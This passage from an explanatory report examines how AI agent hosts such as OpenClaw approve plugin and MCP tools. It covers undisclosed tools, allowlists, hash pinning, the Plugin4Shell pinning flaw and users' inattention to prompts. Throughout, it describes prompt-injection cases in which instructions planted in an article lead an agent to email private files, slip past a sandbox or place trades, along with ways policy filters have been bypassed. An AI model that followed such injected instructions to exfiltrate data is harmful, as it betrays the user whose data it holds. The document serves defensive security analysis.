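Only the second command runs the plugin's code. The command also accepts a display name if no identifier matches, so using the plugin's exact identifier is best. A user who doesn't yet trust the plugin can install it with the `--no-enable` flag and read the manifest before deciding whether to load its code.

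To get the third list, a client such as the control panel sends the Gateway a `tools.effective` request with a session's key. The reply gives each tool's source as core, plugin, channel or MCP. The list is a preview, so an exact audit would also record the tool definitions that the host sends to the model's provider.

The results might look like this for an invented plugin and a user with no brokerage login:

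| Tool | In the manifest | Registered by the code | In the session preview | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `stock_quote` | Yes | Yes | Yes | The lists agree |
| `get_company_news` | Yes | Yes | No | The tool is optional and the user hasn't allowed it |
| `send_report` | No | Yes | Yes | The author forgot to declare it, or hid it |
| `get_dividends` | Yes | No | No | The author deleted the tool but didn't update the manifest |
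| `place_order` | Yes | Name at most | No | A factory returns no tool without a brokerage login |

`send_report` is the most serious mismatch. It appears in the preview, so the host accepted a tool the manifest doesn't mention, and the model can probably call it. The lists can't show whether the author made a mistake or concealed the tool. The user can deny `send_report` by name while investigating.

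`get_company_news` could be missing for several reasons besides the one in the table. OpenClaw's type definitions for its tool planner include reason codes for hidden tools, such as a missing login, a missing setting or a disabled plugin. A name collision would also keep the tool out. In a sandboxed session, plugin and MCP tools must pass an additional allowlist, so the host can remove a server's tools before calling the model even if the server loaded correctly.

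`get_dividends` is probably harmless, but the user should check that the plugin loaded without errors, because a failure partway through loading could leave the same gap. The preview will also contain tools in neither of the plugin's lists. Most will belong to the core or another plugin, and the source and plugin identifier show which. If one has the plugin identifier `stock-quotes`, the plugin probably created it in a way that the inspection didn't reproduce.

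### What the audit can miss

Factories are the main gap, since `inspect --runtime` doesn't call them and the preview covers only one session. If a plugin's factories depend on whether the session is sandboxed, whether the owner is speaking and whether a login exists, there are eight combinations to check. One of the default checks in `openclaw doctor` resolves factory tools, but OpenClaw describes it as a source of schema warnings, so it may not replace a full list.

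MCP tools can also be missing from the preview because it uses only tool lists that the host has already fetched and never connects to a server itself. If there is no usable list, the reply may include a notice such as `mcp-not-yet-connected` or `mcp-stale-catalog`. OpenClaw cautions that a tool's absence from the preview doesn't prove that it is disabled. An auditor should let the session connect to its servers and then request the preview again.

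When an agent uses Code Mode or a search catalogue, the captured request may contain only a few general tools. The auditor then also has to inspect the catalogue behind them, because the model can use the tools in it during the run.

Because `--runtime` runs the plugin's code, a hostile plugin could also detect the inspection and register fewer tools, or interfere with the report. An auditor who suspects this should load the plugin on a separate machine without real credentials and read the source code.

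Three matching lists show only that the tool names agree. An update could leave `stock_quote`'s name unchanged but make its code send the user's watchlist to another company. Comparing descriptions and schemas would catch some changes, but this one would be visible only in the code or network traffic.

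## Whether an undisclosed tool adds anything once its plugin is installed

Suppose an audit finds `send_report`, an email tool not listed on the stock-quote plugin's page. Someone who thinks approval belongs at installation could argue that this changes little, because the user has already let the plugin's code into the host's process, and that code could send email without registering a tool.

This reply is sound if the plugin is malicious and runs in the host's process. It fails in several other cases, including the fairly ordinary one where a plugin isn't malicious but includes an unnecessary tool.

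### The case for approval at installation

Once OpenClaw has loaded a plugin, the plugin's code can read whatever the host can read and send it anywhere. A malicious author can therefore steal a user's API keys without using the model, and the theft won't appear in the tool list or the conversation.

An author whose code already runs in the process has good reason not to use a tool to steal the keys. The model would have to decide to call the tool, the user might notice the call, and the tool's name would show up in an inspection. The presence or absence of an undisclosed tool is therefore weak evidence of whether the plugin's author is malicious.

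A native plugin can also register things other than tools, such as background services, web routes and hooks (functions that the host runs when certain events occur). OpenClaw has a category for plugins that register only hooks. A malicious plugin in that category could spy on its user, and an audit of tools would not detect it.

OpenClaw's safeguards for plugin code mostly help honest authors. One is a library that keeps file operations inside a chosen folder, and another routes network traffic through a proxy that the user controls. OpenClaw acknowledges that the library is not a sandbox and that some kinds of network connection can bypass the proxy.

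The project's security policy follows from this. OpenClaw's *docs(security): clarify trusted plugin boundary*, a change to the policy file, placed plugins in the "trusted computing base", the components on which the security of the whole system depends. Installing or enabling a plugin gives it the same trust as other local code, and OpenClaw expects that such a plugin may read files or run commands. Anyone reporting a vulnerability therefore has to show that a plugin got past a boundary, for example by evading an allowlist, and not just that an installed plugin behaved maliciously. Under the current, shorter policy in OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, users should still treat plugins as trusted code.

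An advisory of 3 March 2026, GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf, applied the trust boundary to `runtime.system.runCommandWithTimeout`, a function that lets plugins run commands on the host. GitLab lists it as a medium-severity command injection weakness, scored 5.3 out of 10, in versions before 2026.2.19, but the description calls it a clarification of the boundary. The score is also odd because it is based on an attack that requires no privileges or user action, while a plugin normally runs only after someone has installed or enabled it. OpenClaw's policy still allows plugins to run commands after the upgrade, though a reader who sees only the rating might think otherwise.

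The policy also helps the maintainers sort reports. Between 10 January and 30 April 2026, GitHub recorded 1,309 security advisories for OpenClaw. OpenClaw published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 rated critical. The project's creator gives "plugins execute code" as an example of an invalid report. The policy is a reasonable way to decide whether OpenClaw has a bug, but a user deciding whether to keep `send_report` needs to know whether the tool is dangerous, which it can be even when OpenClaw works as designed.

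### How much the installation decision has to cover

If installation is the only approval, the checks made at that point matter a lot. In May 2026, OpenClaw still scanned plugins for dangerous code before installing or updating them, and by default it blocked any with critical findings. It has since dropped the built-in block. OpenClaw now trusts packages from its official catalogue and from ClawHub, its marketplace, and warns users before they install from any other new source. Users can also supply their own command to examine the downloaded files and return "allow", "warn" or "block".

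ClawHub vets packages with several scanners, origin checks, and human moderators. It can attach the results to a specific version, and OpenClaw says the ClawHub installer should refuse a version marked as malicious and quarantined. OpenClaw also says that its team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, around 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

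Better scanners might not catch `send_report`. A scanner that looks for malicious code is unlikely to flag a working email tool, and whether the tool is dangerous depends partly on what else the user's agent can do.

The argument also assumes that someone chose to install the plugin. OSV's *CVE-2026-32920* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.12, which automatically loaded plugins from an extensions folder in the workspace without checking that the user trusted them. An attacker could put a malicious plugin in a code project, and it would load when someone downloaded the project and ran OpenClaw there. Under OpenClaw's policy, this kind of loading is a breach, so the flaw doesn't refute the policy. But for users of those versions, a plugin's presence in the host didn't show that they had approved it.

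### Code that can act and actions a model can request

Before the user installs any plugins, the host's process can already read files and open network connections, so OpenClaw's developers could add `send_report` to the core without giving the process any new privileges. Most people would still say the tool made a difference, because it would change who can cause an email to go out. Somebody would otherwise have to write code that sends the email, but the tool lets the model request one, and the model may be following text written by a stranger.

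The same applies to a plugin. Suppose the author of the stock-quote plugin is honest, and the code uses its broad privileges only to fetch prices. A stranger who plants instructions in a news article has no obvious way to use those privileges. If the author then registers `send_report`, the stranger can use them through the model. The code does what its author intended, and the user was right to trust the author, but the user's data still goes to the stranger.

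A stranger could also attack a plugin that has no tools, for example by sending a carefully written message that exploits a bug in a hook that processes incoming messages. But that attack needs a bug, while a tool is designed to let the model choose the action and its inputs.

OpenClaw relies on this distinction for its own built-in tools. It advises users to deny four of them, including `gateway` and `cron`, to any agent that handles untrusted content. `cron` creates scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends. The code for these tools is part of OpenClaw's core and as trusted as any in the system, so the advice makes sense only because the model might misuse the tools.

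The model could once use the `gateway` tool to change OpenClaw's settings, apart from those on a list of forbidden changes. According to OSV, OpenClaw treated the weakness of this arrangement as a high-severity flaw because the model "is not a trusted principal", even though only the agent's owner could reach the tool. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones. The current tool can't write settings. Agents now request most such changes through a separate tool, which requires human approval in restricted runs but not in runs with full access.

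The host's process could presumably write its own settings throughout this period. If only the process's privileges mattered, the model's access to those settings would have been harmless.

OpenClaw does close reports that show only a prompt injection, with no boundary bypassed, because it doesn't count them as bugs. OpenClaw's *Security* still describes prompt injection as unsolved, warns that smaller and cheaper models are easier to hijack, and advises users to assume that the model can be manipulated. OpenClaw's audit command also reports plugin tools that a permissive policy leaves available to the model.

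An undisclosed tool can matter even without prompt injection if several people use the same agent. OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person per agent, and its creator warns that other people who use the agent share its tool access. For example, a cousin who can message the agent in a family group chat can ask it to use `send_report`, though the cousin doesn't gain the plugin's privileges on the computer.

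### Remote servers

The case for approval at installation is much weaker for a remote MCP server, because its code never runs on the user's machine. When a user connects a stock-price server that another company runs, the server receives the host's requests and any credentials sent with them, but it can't open the user's files. It gets the user's private data mainly through tool-call inputs, which the model writes.

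Each new tool can therefore give the server's operator information it couldn't get before. A tool that accepts only a ticker symbol reveals which companies the user asks about. If the operator adds a tool with a free-text field for "background to the question", the field is broad enough that a helpful model may include details of the user's savings, even without an injected article.

A server that runs on the user's own computer is closer to an in-process plugin. Although it runs in a separate process, it can usually read whatever the user's account can read unless something confines it, so a malicious one has little need for an extra tool. Model Context Protocol reported that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. That practice suits local servers better than remote ones.

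### Tools that run outside the sandbox

An extra tool can matter most to users who sandbox their agent. OpenClaw's *What gets sandboxed* lists the tools that move into the sandbox when a user turns it on, including those that run commands and read or write files. The Gateway process stays outside the sandbox, and so do native plugins, which run in that process. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* explains that sandboxed commands have no network access under the default container settings.

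Suppose an article persuades a sandboxed agent to send one of the user's files to a stranger. Uploading the file with a shell command fails because the sandbox has no network access. But the agent can succeed by calling `send_report`, a plugin tool the user doesn't know about, because the tool's code runs in the Gateway.

OpenClaw's additional allowlist for sandboxed sessions can stop this, unless the user allows the plugin's tools as a group. A factory that withholds the tool from sandboxed sessions can also stop it.

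How the author builds the tool also matters. OpenClaw gives plugin factories a helper for sending messages. The host chooses the destination, so the helper can send only to the active conversation. The name `send_report` would fit both a tool that uses this helper and one that accepts any email address from the model. A stranger could do little with the first, at least in a private chat, but a great deal with the second.

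### How one sending tool completes twelve combinations

Whether `send_report` is dangerous also depends on the agent's other tools. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against building an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that can carry an attacker's instructions, and a way to send the data out.

A hypothetical agent has four tools that read private data (files, notes, contacts and a share portfolio) and three that bring in text written by strangers (company news, a discussion forum and product reviews). It has no tool that can send anything out, so there are 4 × 3 × 0 = 0 ways to choose one tool of each kind. The user then installs a plugin with an undisclosed `send_report` tool that can email any address, which raises the number to 4 × 3 × 1 = 12.

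| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Sending | Complete combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| With a fifth private-data tool | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| With `send_report` | 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| With both | 5 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

Whether a tool is harmless or dangerous can depend on the agent's other tools. A fifth private-data tool adds no combinations to an agent that can't send anything, but it adds three once the agent has `send_report`.

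This weakens another argument for approval at installation, that trusting an author includes trusting their choice of tools. A stock-quote plugin's author can judge whether `send_report` is safe alongside the plugin's other tools, but can't know that a user's agent also reads tax returns and discussion forums. MCP's maintainers made the same point about servers, since users routinely combine tools from different servers in one session.

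### What the count leaves out

Whether a tool adds any combinations matters far more than how many it adds. Twelve combinations aren't twelve times as dangerous as one, and the three that involve the share portfolio may matter more than the other nine. The count also doesn't reflect safeguards. If `send_report` could email only the user's own address, it would still add twelve combinations to the count but be of little use to a thief.

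The count also depends on each tool having only one role. An email tool can read private messages, show the model text from strangers and send replies, so it can complete the trifecta by itself. A tool that fetches any web address brings in untrusted content but can also send data out, because the address it requests can contain the data. The invented agent doesn't have this problem because it gets its news, forum posts and reviews from fixed sources.

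Many real agents can probably send messages before any plugin is installed. By default, OpenClaw's built-in `message` tool can send to other conversations, including those on a different chat service. Two settings confine its messages to the current conversation, but they don't limit what the agent can send with shell commands. In an agent with the default settings, `send_report` would add a second way to send information out.

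Some thefts don't need all three kinds of tool in one session. If the user pastes a contract into the conversation, the agent can read that private data without a tool. An agent with a lasting memory could read a secret in one session and send it in another.

The trifecta also covers only data theft. Instructions injected into an article might cause the model to buy worthless shares with `place_order`. That attack needs neither private data nor email, so a count of combinations would not include it.

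### An agent that already has a shell

Some agents can already do almost everything that `send_report` would allow. OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default and lets the agent run shell commands on the host without asking. With an ordinary internet connection, such an agent can use the shell alone to read the user's files, download pages and upload data.

MCP's maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event with an MCP calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's machine. The maintainers considered the code execution tool the decisive part. In their view, a single injected instruction could cause any agent with unrestrained shell access to lose data, whether the shell came from a server or was built into the host.

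This case also shows that the count can overstate what a tool adds. A shell has all three roles, so adding one to the invented agent gives 5 × 4 × 1 = 20 combinations. Adding `send_report` as well doubles that to 5 × 4 × 2 = 40, but an attacker who could already upload any file gains little from an email tool.

The tool may still let the agent avoid a confirmation prompt. If the user has set OpenClaw to require approval before running commands, it also checks commands nested inside common shell wrappers, so a permitted program can't easily be used to run a prohibited one. `send_report` isn't a shell command, so that check doesn't apply to it. Unless the user has set up some other control on tool calls, the plugin's own code determines whether the tool requests permission. If it doesn't, the agent could email a file without the prompt that an upload by shell command would have triggered.

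That prompt is useful only if the user reads it. OpenClaw concedes that prompts can arrive faster than anyone can read them, and that users then switch to a mode that approves everything. For those users, and for anyone who keeps the default setting, there is no prompt for the tool to bypass.

`send_report` might also have a login to the user's email account. A colleague is more likely to open an attachment from the user's address, so the tool could help an attacker reach other people. The agent might be able to use an unrestricted shell to find the same login, but that would take more steps, and some could fail.

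Agents with this much freedom may be common. *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, reported serious failures after twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. OpenClaw's creator objected that the researchers had used "sudo mode", disabled guardrails, allowed broad shell access and left out the sandbox, then presented the results as what users get by default. The objection may be fair about sudo mode and the guardrails, but according to OpenClaw's own documentation, agents by default run commands without asking first and without a sandbox. An extra email tool would therefore probably add little to many users' agents, mainly because those agents are already so exposed.

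### When approval at installation is enough

The answer depends on whom the user has to worry about and what the agent can already do:

| Situation | Does an undisclosed tool add much danger? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious plugin in the host's process | No | The plugin's code can act without the model |
| Malicious MCP server on the user's computer, unconfined | No | The program can use the access of the user's account |
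| Honest plugin in an agent with few other powers | Yes, if the tool can send or change something | A stranger can reach the tool through the model |
| Honest plugin in a sandboxed agent | Yes, if the tool passes the sandbox's allowlist | The tool runs outside the sandbox |
| Remote MCP server | Yes, if the tool's inputs can carry private data | The server can't otherwise reach that data |
| Agent with an unrestricted shell, network access and no prompts | Usually not | The model can already do the same things |

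An audit often can't show the user which row applies, and the remedies differ. If the author made a mistake, the user can deny that one tool and keep the plugin. If the author is malicious, denying the tool leaves the plugin's code running in the host, so the user has to remove the plugin and replace every password and key that the process could read. Until the user knows which case applies, disabling the whole plugin is safer than denying one tool.

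## The case for declaring and approving each tool by name

In the second view of approval, people can agree only to what they have been told about. A plugin should therefore declare all of its tools before installation. The user accepts or refuses each one, and the host blocks any tool the user hasn't accepted.

A host that followed this rule would offer the model only tools that are both registered and approved. In the earlier stock-quote example, the model would get one tool instead of three. Even if the plugin's author registered fifty more, the model would get no undisclosed tools. `place_order` would remain unavailable even after the user connected a brokerage account, because a login doesn't count as approval.

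The rule can't restrain malicious code inside the host's process, because that code doesn't need tools. It is more useful when an honest plugin includes a tool the user doesn't want, or when a remote server adds one. Approval at installation works worst in these cases. Red Hat (2026) describes how a skill in Claude Code can invoke a command, the command can call a script, and the script can reach an MCP server, even though the user has consented only to the installation.

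To approve a plugin's tools before installing it, the user needs a list of them. OpenClaw's manifest comes fairly close, but a good list would include each tool's description and inputs as well as its name.

MCP has no equivalent of the manifest's tool list. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) mentions a proposal, AgentBound, to give MCP servers manifest-style permissions. In Claude Code, a marketplace's entry for a plugin can add commands, agents and skills to those in the manifest, so an inventory made from the plugin's files alone could be incomplete.

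### Allowlists, deny lists and profiles

OpenClaw has two main settings for choosing tools by name, `tools.allow` and `tools.deny`. If a tool is on both lists, the agent doesn't get it. An allowlist blocks any tool that nobody has added to it, while a deny list blocks only the tools it names. A deny list is therefore good for removing a known hazard, such as shell commands, but it doesn't protect against a tool the user has never heard of.

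An allowlist can also fail by being too strict. If a user allows only `query_db` and no loaded plugin registers a tool of that name, OpenClaw stops the run before it calls the model, because the model might otherwise continue without tools and make up query results. This safeguard applies when the allowlist leaves no tools. If the list contains one misspelled name and one correct one, the run presumably continues with only the correctly named tool.

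Writing a full list takes work, so OpenClaw also offers profiles, which are ready-made allowlists that the user can adjust. The `minimal` profile has only a tool for checking the session's status. The `messaging` profile adds tools for sending messages and reading past sessions, and `coding` includes files, shell commands and web searches. The broadest profile, `full`, includes all core tools and optional plugin tools. Users can also set a narrower profile for a particular model provider, which would suit someone who sometimes switches to a cheaper model that is easier to hijack.

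To add a tool to a profile, the user enters it under `alsoAllow`:

```json5
{
  tools: {
    profile: "coding",
    alsoAllow: ["stock_quote"],
    deny: ["bundle-mcp"]
  }
}
```

These settings keep the coding tools, add one tool from the stock-quote plugin, and hide the tools of every configured MCP server. Without the last line, the agent would also get the MCP tools, because both `coding` and `messaging` allow them by default. Someone who chooses `messaging` because it sounds narrow could give the agent a connected server's trading tools.

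Users must enable some powerful tools separately. OpenClaw leaves its full browser tool out of the `coding` profile because the tool can control websites where the user is already logged in. Configuring a tool doesn't enable it. If a user configures shell commands under the `messaging` profile but doesn't add them to `alsoAllow`, the host logs a warning at startup and leaves them off the model's list of tools.

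### Which rules admit next week's tool

Suppose a user approves the stock-quote plugin on Monday, when its only tool is `stock_quote`. The following Monday, an update adds `stock_alert`, which watches for price changes, and `send_report`. The host in this example offers a plugin's tools by default and supports wildcards, in which an asterisk stands for any text. Whether the new tools reach the model depends on the rule the user wrote the week before:

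| Rule written on the first Monday | Admits `stock_alert`? | Admits `send_report`? |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the exact name `stock_quote` | No | No |
| Allow the wildcard `stock_*` | Yes | No |
| Allow the whole plugin, `stock-quotes` | Yes | Yes |
| Allow all plugins | Yes | Yes |
| Deny `place_order`, with no allowlist | Yes | Yes |

Only a rule that gives the exact tool name blocks both tools. The wildcard blocks `send_report` by luck, since the plugin's author chooses the names and could have called it `stock_report`, which the wildcard would allow. Allowing the whole plugin means approving its tools at installation, including any that later versions add.

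A profile can also act as a wildcard. The settings above would allow `send_report` if its author had attached it to the `coding` profile, even though the user entered only `stock_quote`. A user who wants an exact list has to write out the names or deny the extra tools. In Claude Code, approving one plugin can also enable others, because a plugin can name other plugins it depends on, and these start enabled even if they are off by default.

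Approving tools by exact name requires the user to make a decision about every useful addition. Many people avoid such decisions when they can, judging by the rules that Claude Code users write for shell commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created such a rule by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A rule that allows any Python command is nearly as broad as one that allows everything, since the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything.

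Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, ignores the broadest of these rules. Anthropic keeps a list of the patterns to ignore, but concedes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that any such list will be incomplete. A user's own deny list has the same weakness.

A middle course is to have a reusable approval cover only some calls to a tool. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested ConLeash with 16 participants. ConLeash reuses an earlier approval only when a new call falls within set limits on the tool and its inputs. With such limits, a user could approve `send_report` for one address without approving it for others.

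### Pinning what the user approved

Approving a tool by its exact name doesn't prevent the tool from changing later. The developer of `stock_quote` can rewrite its description or change its inputs, and the allowlist entry will still match. *ETDI* (2025), a paper that proposes stronger tool definitions for MCP, explains that a user may never learn of the change because MCP clients often approve a tool by its name and don't verify the full definition again before each call. If the name stays the same, the client shows no new approval prompt. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, likewise found that clients didn't alert users to changed definitions.

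Pinning addresses this by recording exactly what the user approved. The host usually stores a hash, a short string that a program computes from a text or file. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a very different one. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with `d7a8fbb3`, but if you add a full stop to the sentence, the hash begins with `ef537f25`.

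To pin a tool definition, the host writes the name, description, input schema and any annotations in a fixed order and hashes the result. The order has to be fixed because a server might send the same fields in a different order next time, which would change the hash for no good reason. Each time the host receives the definition again, it repeats the calculation and compares the two hashes. Here is how that could look for one tool, with invented hashes:

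| | Approved on 1 June | Received on 8 June |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `stock_quote` | `stock_quote` |
| Description | Returns the latest price in US dollars. | Returns the latest price in the local currency. |
| Input | `ticker` | `ticker` |
| Start of hash | `7c1e90ab` | `e24f03d6` |
| Allowlist check by name | Match | Match |
| Check against the pin | Match | No match |

The allowlist would let the agent keep using a tool whose description had changed. A host that checks the pinned hash can withhold the tool and show the user the old and new descriptions. To show the old description, the host must also store the approved text, because it can't recover the text from the hash.

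A tool's code can change even when its definition is pinned. *ETDI* gives the hypothetical example of a wallpaper tool that keeps its name and version number but starts searching the user's documents for financial files and uploading them. If the definition stays the same, so does its hash. For a plugin stored on the user's computer, the host can also hash the code or pin it to a commit (a recorded snapshot of a code repository). Neither method works for a remote MCP server, because the operator can change the program without sending the host anything to compare.

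A version number is weaker than a hash because the author writes it by hand. Claude Code lets authors put a `version` in the manifest, which normally keeps users on that version until the author changes it. This prevents accidental updates, but the author still decides when to release the next one. For some plugins, including those from marketplaces hosted on claude.ai, the field doesn't hold back updates.

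### Honest and hostile updates

A mismatch shows that a definition changed, but not whether the change is harmful. The change from dollars to local currency in the example is probably an improvement. If the author had instead added an instruction to include the user's shareholdings in every request, the host would have detected the same kind of mismatch. The size of the edit doesn't help much in judging harm, since a single added sentence can redirect the model.

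The host can at least sort changes by which part of the tool they affect. It might request approval for any new tool, any new input that accepts free text, and any annotation that changes from destructive to read-only, but accept the removal of an input automatically. Changes to descriptions are harder to sort because the model uses descriptions as guidance, so a person has to compare the old and new wording.

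*MCP-38* warns of a slower method, in which a server makes small changes that each seem harmless but eventually turn a safe tool into a malicious one. A host makes this easier if it replaces the stored definition after every accepted update and shows only the latest difference. A safer host would keep the last version that someone read in full and show every change since then, so the reviewer would see the small changes together.

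Refusing every update isn't a good answer either, because an old version keeps its bugs, including any in the code that enforces the user's lists. OpenClaw had a bug in that code in the spring of 2026.

### Denied tools that stayed available

The flaw, CVE-2026-44998, was the ordering mistake mentioned earlier, which let tools from bundled MCP and LSP sources bypass the policy filter. LSP, the Language Server Protocol, is a standard that code editors and other programs use to get information about source code.

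For example, an agent has five core tools and two bundled ones, and the user denies two of the core tools and one of the bundled tools. OpenClaw filtered the core tools before adding the bundled ones, so the agent would have five tools, including the bundled one the user denied. Filtering the combined list would have left four.

According to GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), the flaw affected only users who had configured a bundled source of MCP or LSP tools and had set a policy that should have blocked one of those tools. That policy could be a profile, an allow or deny list, a restriction to the agent's owner, or a rule for sandboxes or subagents. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw, which was present in all earlier versions.

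GitLab rates the flaw as medium, at 5.2 out of 10, and describes it as a local bypass of the agent's policy. The flaw did not let strangers take over the host remotely. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.20* also rates it medium but scores it only 2.3, using a newer version of the scoring system. The gap is partly because the two entries differ on whether an attacker needs local access, and because VulnCheck scores the flaw as having no effect on other systems. Neither score can reflect the harm done by the denied tool, which could be negligible for a price lookup but serious for a tool that deletes customer records.

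This kind of mistake also occurs outside OpenClaw. The *Cortex Code changelog*, for a coding agent from the data company Snowflake, lists a fix that enforces plugin policy when the agent discovers, installs, enables or updates a plugin. Another fix extends a read-only restriction on database queries to sessions that use a list of allowed tools. Developers have to apply a policy on every route into the agent, and they can easily miss one.

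Bugs like these don't refute the case for approval by name, since developers can fix them. But a user can't confirm that a list works by reading the settings file, which looked normal in the affected versions of OpenClaw. To test the list, an administrator would have to deny a tool, start a session, and check that the tool's definition is missing from the request to the model.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

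*Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report from the security company AIR by Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman, describes a similar pinning failure in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four install plugins from marketplaces, which can pin each plugin to a commit that someone has reviewed. The agents requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it.

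Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore make the request return different code. The agent would install it and still report the approved pin. The code would then run with the permissions of the person using the agent. The fix is simple in principle. The agent checks which code it fetched and stops if that doesn't match the pin. Constantin (2026) says in *Plugin4Shell*, a news report on the discovery, that the fix takes one line.

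AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that was already installed. The attacker still had to control the repository, for example by stealing a maintainer's account or taking over a project that had changed hands.

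AIR found the problem in May and told the vendors in June. Their responses varied widely:

| Agent | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| OpenAI Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google was retiring the program |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) checked the vendors' own pages and found that Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 don't mention the fix. OpenAI's changelog does include an entry about verifying plugin commits. GitHub's documentation described pinned installations as immune to later changes in a repository's branches, although AIR had reported otherwise. Digital Matters found no advisory from any of the four vendors and no CVE identifier, the usual public reference number for a flaw.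 Someone who decides when to update by reading release notes or searching for CVEs could have missed the problem.

AIR has a commercial interest in making the flaw sound alarming, since it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter and reports that customers of both were unaffected. But the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its main finding. AIR is also right that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent interprets the pin on the user's computer. Even if a marketplace reviews the correct code and publishes the correct hash, the user may still run different code.

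Plugin4Shell affected people whose organisations had followed good practice by reviewing a plugin, recording the exact commit and relying on that record. The episode supports pinning in one respect, because the missing check was one that pinning is supposed to include, comparing the installed code with the recorded commit. It also shows that a pin in a settings file is no evidence that the host makes that comparison.

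### Whether people read what they approve

Even if software enforces a list perfectly, someone still has to read it. Early versions of Android showed users an app's permissions before installation, much as this view proposes doing for tools. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Starting in 2015, Android instead asked for sensitive permissions while an app was running.

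Most data on AI agents also concerns permission requests made during use. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post on auto mode. Most of the commands are probably safe to approve, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic commissioned a more informative experiment, which placed 1,053 paid testers in a coding environment made for the study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

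Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, they would have to be far more careful at work for the 13.6% figure to be reassuring.

Reports from users support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including at least six of those 80, the prompt didn't explain enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show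 how often prompts succeed.

How much attention people give a request also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were presumably poor, but the users must have read enough to form an opinion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and practical matters such as time and fatigue.

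Approving each tool by name requires fewer decisions than approving every call, which should help. A user who connects eight servers with six tools each would make 48 decisions, while an agent can produce hundreds of prompts in one session. But the host would probably present many of the 48 together when the user installs the plugins, and by the end the user may be as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts. Users would probably read a short list of the tools that can send, buy or delete something more carefully than a complete list.

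### Lists kept by organisations

A company can appoint a few people to review tools for all its employees and enforce their decisions on its computers. If 500 employees each had to read 48 tool definitions, they would do 24,000 readings. Two reviewers who each read all 48 would do 96, and they could spend much longer on each definition.

Some hosts already support central control. In GitHub Copilot's command-line version, an organisation can use a managed policy to set which plugins are enabled and which marketplaces the agent uses. Employees can't override these entries, which the plugin screen marks as "Managed". In Claude Code, administrators can set the permission mode for everyone and add rules to auto mode that block certain actions even if an employee requests them.

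These arrangements address the objection about attention better than the one about new tools. GitHub's policy lists plugins and marketplaces, not individual tools, so an approved plugin could presumably add `send_report` next week without the company approving it. To prevent that, the company would need to list exact tool names or pin the plugin's code and review each update. While Plugin4Shell was unfixed in Copilot, even a pinned plugin might not have contained the code that the reviewers read.

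Central lists also take work to maintain, and some companies are moving away from them. Anthropic reports that Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and that its development process no longer depends on hand-maintained command allowlists. This example comes from a vendor's announcement and concerns shell commands, which people can write in endless variations. A company's plugins have a limited number of tools, so they are easier to list in full.

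A reviewer at headquarters also can't know what an employee will ask the agent to do. A company may approve `send_report` because its finance team needs to email monthly figures. The same approval would let the agent email the payroll file to a stranger if it read an instruction to do so in a news article. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites Michael and Roesner's review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, and a reviewer can't determine either from a tool's name.

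## The case for limiting what tool calls can do

A user who approves `send_report` by name allows it to send the payroll file as well as the monthly figures. In the third view of approval, the host should distinguish between those two calls and limit what each can read, change or send. It should apply the same limits to built-in tools, approved plugin tools and tools the user has never heard of.

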